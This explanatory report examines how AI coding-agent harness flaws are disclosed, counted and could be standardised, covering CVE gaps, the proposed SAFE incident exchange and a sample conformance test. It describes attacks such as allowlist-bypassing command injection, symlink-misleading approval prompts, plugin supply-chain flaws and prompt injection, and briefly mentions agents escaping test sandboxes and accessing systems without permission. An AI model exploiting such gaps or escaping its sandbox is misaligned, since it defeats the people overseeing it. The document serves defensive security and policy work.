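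Plugin4Shell shows why the timing of disclosure is difficult. OpenAI's public changelog lists the check it had added to Codex by 12 August, but Air Security didn't publish until 17 September. If the changelog entry appeared with the fix, anyone who read it had about five weeks to look for the same gap in other agents. That would have put slower vendors' customers at risk, but it would also have given any vendor that reads its competitors' changelogs a chance to fix the flaw.

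A coordinator could tell every affected vendor at once and agree on a publication date with them. It might also know of products the researcher hadn't tested. CERT/CC and national agencies sometimes do this work. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a researcher could ask a coordinator to act as a neutral third party, or to pass on the report anonymously, if the vendor is known for treating reporters badly.

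The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a newer candidate, Akrites, on 25 June. Its founding backers include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and GitHub, so most of the large harness vendors already support it. According to InfoQ (2026), participants validate flaws privately, work on patches with the software's maintainers and release the details together. This should help maintainers who receive reports of the same flaw from several organisations.

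Akrites concentrates on critical open-source software. It would suit a case like the flaw in the login library that OpenCode borrowed, where one fix can protect every program that uses the library. It seems less suited to GhostApproval, where vendors made the same mistake in separate products, some of them closed-source. A coordinator for such a case would need a list of harness makers and a contact at each.

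Some security specialists doubt that private coordination still works. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that people should treat any flaw found with a publicly available model as already public, because somebody else may have found it with a similar model and not told anyone. He would refuse to keep such flaws secret and would work on the patch in the open, since secrecy also slows the repair.

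Harness research partly supports publishing flaws immediately, because others may find them anyway. Cato and Wiz reported link flaws in Cursor only eight days apart, and several contestants at Pwn2Own used vulnerabilities that the vendors already knew about. But immediate publication would help attackers against every product that still lacked a patch. When a flaw affects six vendors, the slowest may take a long time to fix it, and its customers may have no protection except to stop using the agent. A short period of secrecy with a fixed end date seems a reasonable compromise, provided that every known harness maker gets the report at the start.

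### Eighty reports and eighteen CVEs

The best evidence of how much is missing from the public record comes from *Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws they had found in many coding agents. They made more than 81 reports before they stopped counting, and these led to 18 CVEs.

One group of flaws allowed command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run a command it should have blocked. Harnesses often run allowlisted commands without asking the user. One line can contain several commands, so the harness must separate them before checking each against the allowlist. Its designers assumed the harness would interpret the line the same way as the shell, the program that runs the commands.

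Gemini CLI failed this test twice on Windows. At first, a bug made it run commands in a different shell from the one its checker was built for, and the check fell back to comparing only the start of the line. Google's initial fix let the checker separate commands correctly. But PowerShell, the shell it was checking, is also a full programming language, and the checker missed code that can start a program without counting as a command. Google had corrected the first error but still assumed that the checker would recognise everything the shell might run.

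The table shows how many command-injection flaws the researchers reported in each product. A reserved CVE has a number but no public details yet.

| Product | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 2 |
| Kiro | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 2 | 1, reserved |
| Cline, Crush, Kilo Code and OpenCode | 1 each | 1 each, all reserved |
| Codex, Copilot in VS Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, Amp, Codebuff, Qodo and Zencoder | 1 each | 0 |
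| **Total** | **26** | **7, of which 5 reserved** |

At the time of the talk, a customer could look up only two of these CVEs, both for Claude Code. The ratio of CVEs to reports was no higher for the other groups of flaws. The researchers count 43 reports and nine CVEs for file access, and 13 reports and one CVE for sandbox escapes.

A missing CVE doesn't always mean a vendor ignored a serious flaw. One CVE can cover several reports, and the researchers acknowledge that not everyone considers this kind of attack severe. They say most of the big vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. The researchers received about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. No Google or OpenAI product has a CVE in any of the three groups, so both companies evidently paid for findings that had no public identifier.

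CVE counts are a poor way to compare products. Across the three groups, Claude Code had 14 reports and three CVEs, while Codex had ten reports and no CVEs. A customer who looked only at the CVEs would conclude that Codex had no such problems. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that an agent with few CVEs probably doesn't have few vulnerabilities.

### Why the identifier matters

Companies use software that compares the versions they have installed with lists of CVEs. If a flaw has no CVE, this software usually misses it, and a company may not know it needs to update.

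A CVE identifier helps other vendors tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. This can be hard even with an identifier, as with the Cursor CVE that Wiz and Cato both claim. Without one, engineers have to compare write-ups that may use different names for the same mistake, or the same name for different mistakes.

A CVE also doesn't show how common a mistake is. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most agents handled links with the same unsafe fallback that Cato reported in Cursor, but engineers at other companies can't tell from Cursor's CVE record that their own products probably have it too.

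Some failures don't fit the CVE system. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no vulnerability to identify or patch. That is true of some of the agents that escaped from tests, but less so of the harness flaws in the table, where the vendor could change the software.

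### Do vendors act on a competitor's disclosure?

A fix would be good evidence that vendors learn from each other if it cited a competitor's advisory, or if it came after a competitor's disclosure but before anyone reported the flaw to the vendor that fixed it. Anthropic's symlink warning comes close, because the company says it shipped the warning before Wiz's report, but Anthropic credits an internal review rather than another company's disclosure. Plugin4Shell isn't evidence either way, because Air Security told all four vendors about it in the same month.

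Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that every type of flaw they studied affected many agents, which suggests that vendors weren't learning from each other quickly. But they may have tested many of the products before any of the findings were public, in which case the vendors had nothing to learn from yet. Researchers could test this better by picking one well-publicised flaw and checking what competing open-source harnesses changed in the following months. These harnesses' change histories are public, so the work wouldn't require the vendors' help.

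### A common name for the same mistake

Vendors could find related flaws more easily if they classified them the same way. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains, is the older of the two main lists. Each entry describes a type of mistake that can occur in any product. CVE records often include a CWE number, which engineers can use to find similar flaws elsewhere. Akrites plans to use both, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

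The security organisation OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list's categories are much broader than CWE's and describe the main risks of using agents. The next table classifies four flaws from earlier sections under both lists. The matches are based on the categories' definitions and are not official classifications.

| Flaw | Closest OWASP category | Closest CWE entry | What the labels miss |
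|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin4Shell | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Download of code without integrity check (CWE-494) | Little; the CWE entry describes the mistake well |
| GhostApproval | Human-agent trust exploitation | Improper link resolution before file access (CWE-59) | The CWE entry covers the link but not the misleading prompt |
| OpenAI's shared folder | Memory and context poisoning | Trust boundary violation (CWE-501) | The second run had more authority than the first |
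| Claude Code's published report | Tool misuse and exploitation | Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | An earlier "read-only" decision let the agent read the secret |

The lists work well for Plugin4Shell, where somebody left out a familiar check, but less well for trust handoffs. The OWASP categories mostly describe how an attack works or what it achieves, so the two handoffs in the table fall under different headings. An engineer who looked up the shared folder might inspect every file the agent reads at the start of a run, but would have no reason to check what happens to a report at the end.

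Other CWE entries cover parts of the problem. "Time of check to time of use" (CWE-367) applies when something changes after a program has checked it. This fits a plugin repository that changes after a review, but not OpenAI's job, where the classification was still correct when the second run used it. "Confused deputy" (CWE-441) describes the danger of the second stage but not the earlier decision that made the request look safe.

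These entries are still a useful starting vocabulary. To describe a trust handoff, a report would also have to state where one part of the harness made the safety decision, where another relied on it, and what the second part could do that the first could not. Vendors could add those three facts to an advisory without waiting for a new category.

### What SAFE would require

The other way to build shared understanding is to collect incidents from many companies and look for common causes. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal to do this for AI systems, published in draft on 4 August 2026 by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia started. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), companies now often investigate AI security incidents internally, and what they learn stays inside the company.

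Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that the draft would require members to disclose cases in which an AI system accessed someone else's system without authorisation or breached confidential information. Members would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. The rule would apply regardless of the agent's intent, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

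After an incident, a member would preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. It would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers of a credible data exposure. The member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where legal and security constraints allow, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

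SAFE would then look for controls that had failed repeatedly and recommend improvements. It might also publish reusable tests and configurations. These would be more useful to a harness vendor than a list of incidents, because its engineers could run the tests on their own product. Microsoft has already contributed related tools to the alliance. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes RAMPART, which turns incidents and the findings of simulated attacks into repeatable tests, and Clarity, which helps teams question their design assumptions before they write code.

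SAFE appears to define an incident more broadly than the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA do. Its definition would apparently include a leak of confidential information caused by prompt injection, which the October definition leaves out.

It is less clear whether SAFE would cover most of the flaws that researchers have reported in harnesses, because a researcher who breaks into a test machine with dummy credentials hasn't caused a breach. The draft does cover certain near misses, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. The paper itself counts events that could have caused harm but didn't, and a laboratory attack might or might not qualify. SAFE would be most useful for failures that researchers never see, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox at a customer's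 site. Krell expects reports of such near misses to be the most valuable, because companies don't normally publish them.

### Confidential, but without legal protection

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about safety problems. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness could act as the flight recorder because it has a record of everything the agent does, which is a good reason to involve harness makers. But the harness may be the part that failed, so its record needs to be checked against logs that neither the agent nor the harness can alter. Full records may also contain passwords and customers' data, and a central collection of them would attract attackers.

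The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report through the aviation reporting system. But Axios found no formal safe harbour in the SAFE draft, so a company that admitted a mistake could still face a lawsuit or an investigation. An Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but they may be less willing when a report would describe their own serious failure. Confidentiality helps, but the draft also asks members to publish a preliminary account, and courts can sometimes force a company to hand over confidential documents.

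The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control. SAFE would focus on learning rather than enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that missed a deadline or failed to report.

### Who takes part?

The alliance grew from about two dozen founding members on 27 July to more than 120 organisations by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. Several companies that make coding agents take part, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cognition, which makes Windsurf. GitLab, which also runs its own agents, announced on 19 October that it had joined, in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).

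Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the alliance by 9 October. These companies make the three agents in which Meged found the trust handoffs. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that several big companies were not members and that hundreds of others were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He didn't say whether OpenAI was among those waiting. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they may not object to its general aims.

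Nvidia's role could have discouraged some companies from joining. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the alliance's move in September because it put the work under a more neutral organisation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all support Akrites, which the Linux Foundation also runs, so the foundation is unlikely to be the obstacle. But Akrites mostly asks them to help repair open-source software, whereas SAFE would ask them to report their own agents' failures.

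The three companies do share some information elsewhere. They have published accounts of incidents and belong to the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI. Membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance doesn't yet commit anyone to report anything, because SAFE is only a proposal. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance has continued with other work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that some members helped develop Model Risk Bench, a set of tools released on 1 December for testing models and reducing their risks.

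## Would a formal standard work better than shared understanding?

Vendors can learn about each other's failures from researchers' write-ups and, if SAFE goes ahead, from incident reports. Neither obliges them to fix a kind of flaw the whole industry knows about. A formal standard would, but its value depends on what it requires and how testers apply it, so it makes sense to start with a single requirement.

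Misleading approval prompts are a good subject for one, because they offer the best evidence of a mistaken belief that several vendors hold. The requirement could read:

> Before a harness asks a person to approve an action, it must show what the action will really affect. When it carries out the action, it must check that the target is still the one the person approved, and stop if it isn't.

No standards body has proposed this wording. It is an illustration, and so is the test described below.

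The first sentence deals with prompts that name a link instead of the real file. The second follows Meged's advice to check again at the point of use, since another program could change which file a name points to while the user is reading the prompt. There can still be a brief gap between that check and the write. A harness can close the gap by opening the file once, checking what it has opened, and writing to that same open file.

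An edit has one obvious target, but a shell command may not, and no software can predict in every case which files another program will change. The harness could show where such a command may write, enforce that limit with a sandbox, and ask again if the command needs anything else.

### A test that a harness can fail in two ways

A conformance test should give the same result every time, but models don't always respond the same way. One solution is to replace the model with a script in the attack half of the test. The script requests the hostile action in every case, as if an attacker had already deceived the model. A second script replaces the user and approves a permission prompt only if the file named in it is on a list of files that may change. Monitoring software outside the harness records which files actually change.

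This lets a tester measure whether consent was informed. The scripted user refuses if the prompt names the real file, so the file stays unchanged. If the prompt names only the link, the user approves and a protected file changes. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which a protected file changes.

| Test case | What the harness must do |
|---|---|
| A file name in the workspace leads to a file outside it | Name the real file in the prompt, or refuse |
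| The name leads somewhere else after the user approves | Stop, or ask again |
| The harness can't work out where the name leads | Refuse the action |
| The agent makes the change with a shell command instead of the editing tool | Give the same protection |
| The user hasn't answered yet | Change nothing |

A harness would need an attack success rate of 0% to pass. That is strict, but ordinary code makes these checks and should get them right every time.

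A harness could score 0% by refusing every edit, so the other half of the test measures utility. A real model works through ordinary programming tasks, once with the new check and once without it. The vendor could supply a version without the check, or the tester could use the last release before it. Some of the projects should contain harmless links, because developers use links to share files between projects. To pass, a harness might reasonably have to complete at least 95% as many tasks with the check as without it, and show at most 10% more prompts. The prompt limit matters because people stop reading prompts. Both numbers are judgement calls that a standards committee would surely debate.

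Attack tests with a real model need many more runs. After *n* independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 26% after ten runs, the number Zhu and colleagues used for each combination, and 1% after 300. This bound applies only to the attacks tested. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information, cites a study of 12 defences against which fixed attacks had reportedly almost never succeeded. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

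Fixed test cases are a better test of a harness's file checks than of a model's resistance, because the file checks are code that does the same thing on each run. A vendor could still write code that handles only the published cases, so the tester should keep some variations secret.

### What would the test catch?

All six GhostApproval products would have failed in the versions that Wiz tested. Several other flaws would have got through:

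| Flaw | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval | Caught | The prompt named the link, or the write came before approval |
| SymJack | Caught, if the test includes shell commands | The copy bypassed protections on the editing tool |
| Plugin4Shell | Missed, unless "target" includes the exact version of the code | The plugin's name was right but its contents weren't |
| Gemini CLI's ineffective allowlist | Missed | Nobody was there to approve anything |
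| OpenAI's shared folder | Missed | The first run changed a real file inside its own workspace |
| The leak through Hugging Face's download counters | Missed | The request went to the site it named |
| AI Now's hostile program | Missed | A program's name doesn't reveal what it will do |

The missed flaws include all the CI cases that led Meged to ask whether the industry needs a standard. Those workflows run without approval prompts, so a rule about prompts can't protect them.

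More requirements could cover some of these flaws. A standard could say that an operator's restrictions must apply to every action, in every mode. The tester would set an allowlist, have the script request an action outside it, and check whether the action ran. Gemini CLI would have failed this test. Another rule could forbid a run from loading instructions that a less trusted run could write, which would have caught OpenAI's shared folder. But the industry knows to write these rules only because Meged found the flaws. A standard built this way would always trail the latest research, although it could stop vendors from repeating old mistakes.

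### A rule about results or a rule about design?

The sample requirement specifies a result and leaves the method to the vendor. A design rule might instead require a harness to convert every symbolic link to its full path before it shows a prompt. Engineers would know exactly what to build, and an assessor could check for it in the code.

Cursor might have passed the design rule, because in Ravia's account it did try to resolve links and went wrong only when it couldn't. The rule would also burden a harness that edits a separate copy of the project and shows the user every real change at the end, though that design already prevents the problem in another way. A results rule would handle both products correctly, but passing it would show only that a harness handles the cases tested.

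The AARM specification mixes rules that require a result with rules that require a particular design. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter by one of the specification's co-leads, lists the criteria. One requires a result, that a denied action have no effect on its target system. Another prescribes a design by naming the cryptographic algorithms that a product may use to sign its records. Prescribing a design makes sense for cryptography, because a few designs have had years of scrutiny and home-made ones tend to fail.

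AARM permits four designs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the one best placed to detect the real file behind a link, but it can't fully conform by itself because it has too little information about the user's purpose. A product could therefore resist the symlink attacks very well and still fail to conform.

### Buyers can't see what they are getting

A developer can judge in a day or two whether an agent writes good code, but can't easily tell whether its allowlist has any effect. A familiar economic argument for standards is that when buyers can't tell which products are more secure, a vendor earns little by spending more on security. Resilient Cyber makes a related case for AARM, whose requirements it says can be "objectively evaluated rather than subjectively interpreted."

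The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme gives some idea of what a simple standard can achieve. It certifies organisations instead of products and covers five areas of basic security. According to DSIT, the government's technology department, the basic level is a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. A Plus certificate lasts one year.

In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The government has also cited this figure as proof that the scheme works. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%.

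The lower number of claims among certified organisations doesn't prove that the scheme works, because organisations that seek certification probably differ from those that don't. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the uncertified group makes 100 claims while the certified group makes eight. If the certified group is more careful and would have made only 20 claims without the scheme, then the scheme reduced its claims by 60%, not the 92% difference between the groups. CyberSmart also mentions that certification often comes with free insurance, so the two groups may not hold similar policies. The scheme may well help, but the difference in claims doesn't show by how much.

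The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, about 0.6% of the more than 5 million that were eligible. In the year to June 2025, the UK government counted 38,591 certificates at the basic, self-assessed level and 12,477 at the independently tested level. A harness standard would have fewer companies to persuade, and a handful of vendors account for much of the market. But most companies that had a choice would probably also choose self-assessment.

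Certificates can mislead buyers too. The US government's Orange Book was an early standard for secure computer systems, and C2 was one of its levels. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes one panelist as saying of systems evaluated at C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." An independent laboratory could inform buyers by publishing harness comparisons without any certificate, though somebody would have to pay for it.

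### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

Vendors disagreed about whether GhostApproval was a flaw. A formal standard would settle what counts as a flaw before the next report. Customers could compare products against one definition, and researchers would know which findings a vendor had to accept.

The vendors would help write the definitions in a formal standard. A committee that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might agree that a vendor has no further duty to warn users once they trust a folder. While the vendors disagree, as they do now, outsiders can at least point to one that did better.

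Something similar has happened under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where a dispute over threat models became a dispute over the scope of certification. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 updates to certified products that had a known vulnerability. Several of the updates described the vulnerability as outside the certification's scope, with the reasoning in a report that the public can't see.

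A standard would probably still help if its drafts were public. Vendors would then have to defend their exclusions once, publicly, instead of separately to each researcher.

### Safe settings and lost customers

Hayum and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that most users won't configure security themselves, so they want developers to build in safe rules about when an agent must stop for approval. Competition could discourage this. Network isolation greatly reduced utility in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so a vendor that switched it on for everyone might lose customers to a rival that didn't. A binding rule would apply to both vendors. The argument about competition is an inference from the benchmark, and nobody has shown that customers leave for this reason.

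However, some evidence suggests that vendors may improve security on their own. Hayum and colleagues themselves write that security, more than capability, is increasingly what stops organisations from adopting agents, so a safer product might attract business customers. Google tightened Gemini CLI's trust model on its own, knowing that this would break some workflows. Meged told Help Net Security that a single vendor can make meaningful improvements, and that some had done so after his reports.

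The argument is therefore strongest for protections that greatly reduce utility. It is weak for the sample requirement, because showing the right file name barely reduces utility and no vendor needs to wait for its competitors to do it first.

A standard would also have to allow for different users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some people have more skill and tolerance for risk than others. A rule about defaults could let these more skilled and risk-tolerant users switch a protection off if the harness made the consequences clear.

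### Can a standard keep up?

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report on a workshop of industrial and academic researchers, says that developers are rapidly redesigning agents' architectures and protocols, and that security has to evolve with them. Claude Code, one such harness, went from version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026 to 2.1.179 on 16 June, which is 147 steps in 131 days. At that rate, a certificate for one exact version would be out of date within about a day.

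Certification can be slower than the software it covers, as it has been under FIPS 140, the North American standard for cryptographic modules. These modules encrypt data and protect keys, and US federal agencies have to buy validated ones. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a NIST draft, write that software modules now have product cycles of weeks or months, while testing and validation have recently taken up to two years. They blame the delays on limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents.

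The delay forces agencies that must use validated cryptography to choose between a validated version and a patched one when somebody finds a vulnerability. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that a validation applies only to the version the laboratory tested, so the patched version loses its validated status while the vulnerable one keeps it. NIST calls this a dilemma. It strongly recommends patching first and validating afterwards, and has an expedited process for updates that fix a published CVE.

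NIST is also automating the work and is bringing the new tools into use in 2026. Testing laboratories can submit evidence in a standard format and find out immediately if something is missing. People will still review submissions to make sure they make sense. But the project has concentrated on modules new to the programme and leaves updates that only fix a CVE, where delay does the most harm, to a later phase.

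A harness standard could avoid much of this by certifying a vendor's testing process instead of a single version. The vendor would run the conformance test on every release and publish the result, and an assessor would repeat some of the tests. The attack half of the sample test needs no model or human judgement, so a vendor could run it overnight.

Resilient Cyber has another answer to the speed objection. Whatever its internal design, an agent eventually has to act on an outside system, so a rule about that action should survive changes of model and design. That seems right for a rule that specifies results, since a rule that named today's components would become outdated much faster.

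### Certified products that weren't secure

Getting a certificate can become the goal instead of the security it was supposed to show. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes two examples from banking.

Shoppers typed their card PINs into the Ingenico i3300 terminal. Its sellers advertised that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which required protection against devices that record PINs. Murdoch and colleagues found that it was trivial to tamper with, and criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

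A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but the government body that issues the certificates had never been involved. The UK banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme and called approved devices "evaluated" instead of "certified". The researchers couldn't learn which laboratory had done the work and were refused a copy of the report. A weak scheme had thus used a stronger one's name. A future "harness certified" label would be just as easy to imitate unless it were protected.

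The other product, IBM's 4758, was properly certified. This device stored banks' cryptographic keys and reached the highest level of FIPS 140. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the banking software that decided what people could do with the keys. A flaw in that banking software let an attacker extract the keys without touching the tamper protection. A certificate for harnesses could similarly cover the sandbox but not the editor or git, which later act on the files that leave the sandbox.

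Murdoch and colleagues also object that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where this had happened. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

Janovsky and colleagues provide the best evidence for certification. They compared thousands of Common Criteria certificates with the US database of known vulnerabilities and found that six of nine requirements, including independent testing and test coverage, were linked to less severe vulnerabilities. But stricter requirements were only very weakly linked to fewer vulnerabilities, and certified products had much the same types of weakness as open-source software.

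The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.35. The researchers call this a strong relationship, though most statisticians would probably call it modest. It also doesn't establish cause, since companies that pay for stricter evaluation may write better software anyway. The researchers had to leave out smart cards, a large group of certified products, because their makers rarely report flaws to that database. Still, the pattern gives some support to a standard that consists mostly of independent tests.

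### Who pays for the tests?

According to Janovsky and colleagues, a Common Criteria certificate takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Google could pay that for a harness but a volunteer project could not, and 27 of the 40 harnesses that Zhu and colleagues surveyed are open-source. If customers insisted on a certificate, they might have fewer products to choose from and less code that outsiders can inspect.

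A free, automated test would remove most of this burden, and the basic level of Cyber Essentials shows that a scheme can begin with self-assessment. The attack half of the sample test would cost very little to run. The utility half is more expensive because it requires paying for a real model to complete hundreds of tasks. Large vendors could fund those runs for open-source projects, as they already fund repairs to shared software through Akrites. Resilient Cyber reports that some products already conform to AARM, which suggests that its requirements are practical, but the cost of conformance for a small project is still unclear.

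### When everyone follows the same design

A standard can also spread a mistake. The original Wi-Fi standard specified an encryption method called WEP. In 2001 researchers showed how to break it, which left every product that relied on WEP exposed, even if its maker had followed the standard carefully. MCP is a milder example, since OX Security found the same permissive default in products that adopted the protocol's SDKs.

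Harness makers have already converged on one design without a standard. Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw all added hooks that can check an action before it runs, without coordinating. This supports the idea that a shared understanding can be enough. But several harnesses let a project supply its own hooks, which is a weakness, and a standard that required hooks without saying who may write them could have spread it to more products. A standard that specifies results instead of a design is safer here, because vendors can meet it in different ways and are less likely to fail together.

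The browser's same-origin rule is the best precedent for shared understanding. It prevents a script on one website from reading a user's data on another. Netscape introduced it in 1995, and other browser makers adopted it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, didn't publish its specification of the idea, RFC 6454, until December 2011, so the web's main security boundary depended mostly on common practice for about 16 years.

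That practice had gaps. Internet Explorer, for example, ignored part of the web address when it decided whether two pages came from the same place. Browser makers also had an incentive to agree, which harness vendors lack. A website has to work in every browser, so differences between browsers cause visible problems for everyone, but nothing breaks if Cursor and Codex word their approval prompts differently.

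Writing the rule down didn't settle everything either. RFC 6454 lets browsers differ in how they treat files on the user's own machine, so a vendor could have followed it and still had the flaw that let local pages read the whole disk in three of the harnesses' built-in browsers.

### Prompt injection has no complete fix

Hayum and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify an agent or test it exhaustively, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters. Even after retraining a model, developers struggle to confirm that a vulnerability is gone. It would therefore be impossible to meet a standard that required models to resist all prompt injection. A standard that set a maximum attack success rate might certify products that a patient attacker could still defeat.

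This is a good reason to keep such a requirement out of the standard, but it doesn't rule out a standard for harnesses. The sample test starts from a successful attack on the model, so the lack of a complete fix for the model doesn't matter. Resilient Cyber cites research in which agents followed the operator's policy 48% of the time without an outside monitor and 93% of the time with one. Controls outside the model evidently help a great deal, and a tester can check them.

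When a second model reviews the agent's actions, a conformance test can't treat that model like ordinary code. A standard could require the harness to stop when the reviewer is unavailable, and require the vendor to publish how often attacks get past the reviewer, but it couldn't guarantee that the reviewer will be right.

### Between a standard and an understanding

A public test suite would be the simplest step between informal knowledge and a full standard. At the workshop that Nichols and colleagues describe, participants repeatedly said that the lack of a standard testing environment made it hard to compare agents side by side. The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security issues have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing. Browser makers already share a public test suite called web-platform-tests. A browser that fails one of the tests can still be released,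 but anyone can see the failure.

A harness suite could work the same way. The symlink cases could go in first, followed by a new case each time a researcher published a flaw. A vendor that disputed a case could explain why on the results page. This would turn shared understanding into tests that engineers can run. If a standards body later wanted a conformance test, much of the work would already be done.

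Customers also need to know what a harness contains. In June 2017, a memo to EU member states warned of a flaw in certain smart cards and named two certified products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and its government didn't learn of the problem until September, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Nichols and colleagues recommend a "bill of materials" for agents, a list of components that would help people trace such a flaw. This list would have helped with OpenCode's login library, but not with a mistake that each vendor made in its own code.

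A neutral body could also issue identifiers for flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that took over AARM in April 2026, may now assign CVEs for agent vulnerabilities. This could help when a small vendor fixes a flaw without announcing it. It is less clear whether the Alliance could issue a CVE against the wishes of a large vendor that assigns its own.

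Procurement rules can make any of these measures binding on companies that want a particular customer's business. The UK government has linked Cyber Essentials to winning government contracts. It also says organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers, although the same doubts about selection apply.

A buyer can even correct a standard's side effects. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers a patched cryptographic module without validation to a validated one with a known vulnerability. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires providers to document whether each module is validated or is an updated version of a validated one, so the agency buying the service can see the exception.

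A large customer could do the same for harnesses by asking each vendor to publish its test results for the current release and explain any failures. It wouldn't need to wait for a finished standard, and it could accept an urgent patch before the patch's test results were ready. Individual developers lack that bargaining power, but vendors commonly ship the same harness to everyone, so a repair that one large customer insisted on would usually reach those developers too.
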